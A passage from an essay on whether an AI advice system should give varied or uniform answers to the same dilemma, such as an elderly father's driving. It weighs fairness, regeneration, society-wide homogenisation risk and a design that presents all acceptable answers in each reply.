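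Each answer is defensible on its own, just as either of James's walks home would have looked rational. The women would see a problem only when they compared answers, because nothing about their fathers explains the difference. Many people think similar cases should be treated alike, and a random number isn't a relevant difference between two fathers. One could reply that neither woman has been wronged, since each received acceptable advice and had the same chance of every answer. Two sensible friends might have disagreed in the same way. But a woman who asks a friend knows she is hearing one person's opinion, while a user who sees a single confident reply may think it is the only right answer.

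The objection carries more weight when the output is binding than when it is advice a daughter can ignore. If a licensing office used the same system to decide which elderly drivers keep their licences, random differences between similar cases would be hard to defend, even if every decision fell within the acceptable range. Variety also lets people regenerate replies until they get the answer they want. With the filter, a user who does this reaches C after 6.3 tries on average, compared with about 630 under best-of-4.

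Fixing the random seed for each prompt would give identical prompts identical answers. But two women could still get opposite advice because one wrote "my dad" and the other wrote "my father", and that difference in wording justifies opposite advice no better than chance does. Different advice is easier to justify when it reflects differences between the cases, such as the fathers' driving records.

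Uniformity also creates risks at the scale of a whole society. Best-of-16 recommends the driving test to 99.7% of families. Suppose, for illustration, that A, B and C each have an independent 10% chance of being bad advice. Best-of-16 then has a 10% chance of misleading almost every family. The filter misleads the same share of families on average, but the chance that all three answers are bad is only 0.1%. The chance that at least some families are misled rises to 27%.

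Variety also produces evidence, because if no family leaves the decision to the father, nobody finds out how that works. James made a related claim in his 1880 essay, that communities change when individuals have unusual ideas and others adopt or reject them. He didn't think every such change was an improvement, but a society in which everyone consults the same adviser would have fewer ideas to select from. This doesn't justify variety about everything, since nobody gains if one family in 20 reads that a false report is a good idea.

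Jiang and colleagues found that different companies' models give similar answers, so changing provider may not give a user a second opinion. In the study of Olmo 3, answers on contested topics became much more alike but still often contradicted one another, so a system may have both faults at once. These studies did not examine what readers did with the answers.

Scoring one answer at a time can't reveal either fault, a limitation Glaese and colleagues noted in Sparrow's rules. To find these faults, a developer has to send the same dilemma many times, in several wordings, and group the replies by recommendation.

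One way to reduce both faults is to include the variety within each reply. If the system presents every acceptable answer it finds in a pool of 16, two women who ask the same question will both see A, B and C about 85% of the time. Their replies then agree, and neither woman is limited to one view. This suits advice, where the reader decides. A licensing office can't send a driver three rulings, and there equal treatment should matter more than variety.
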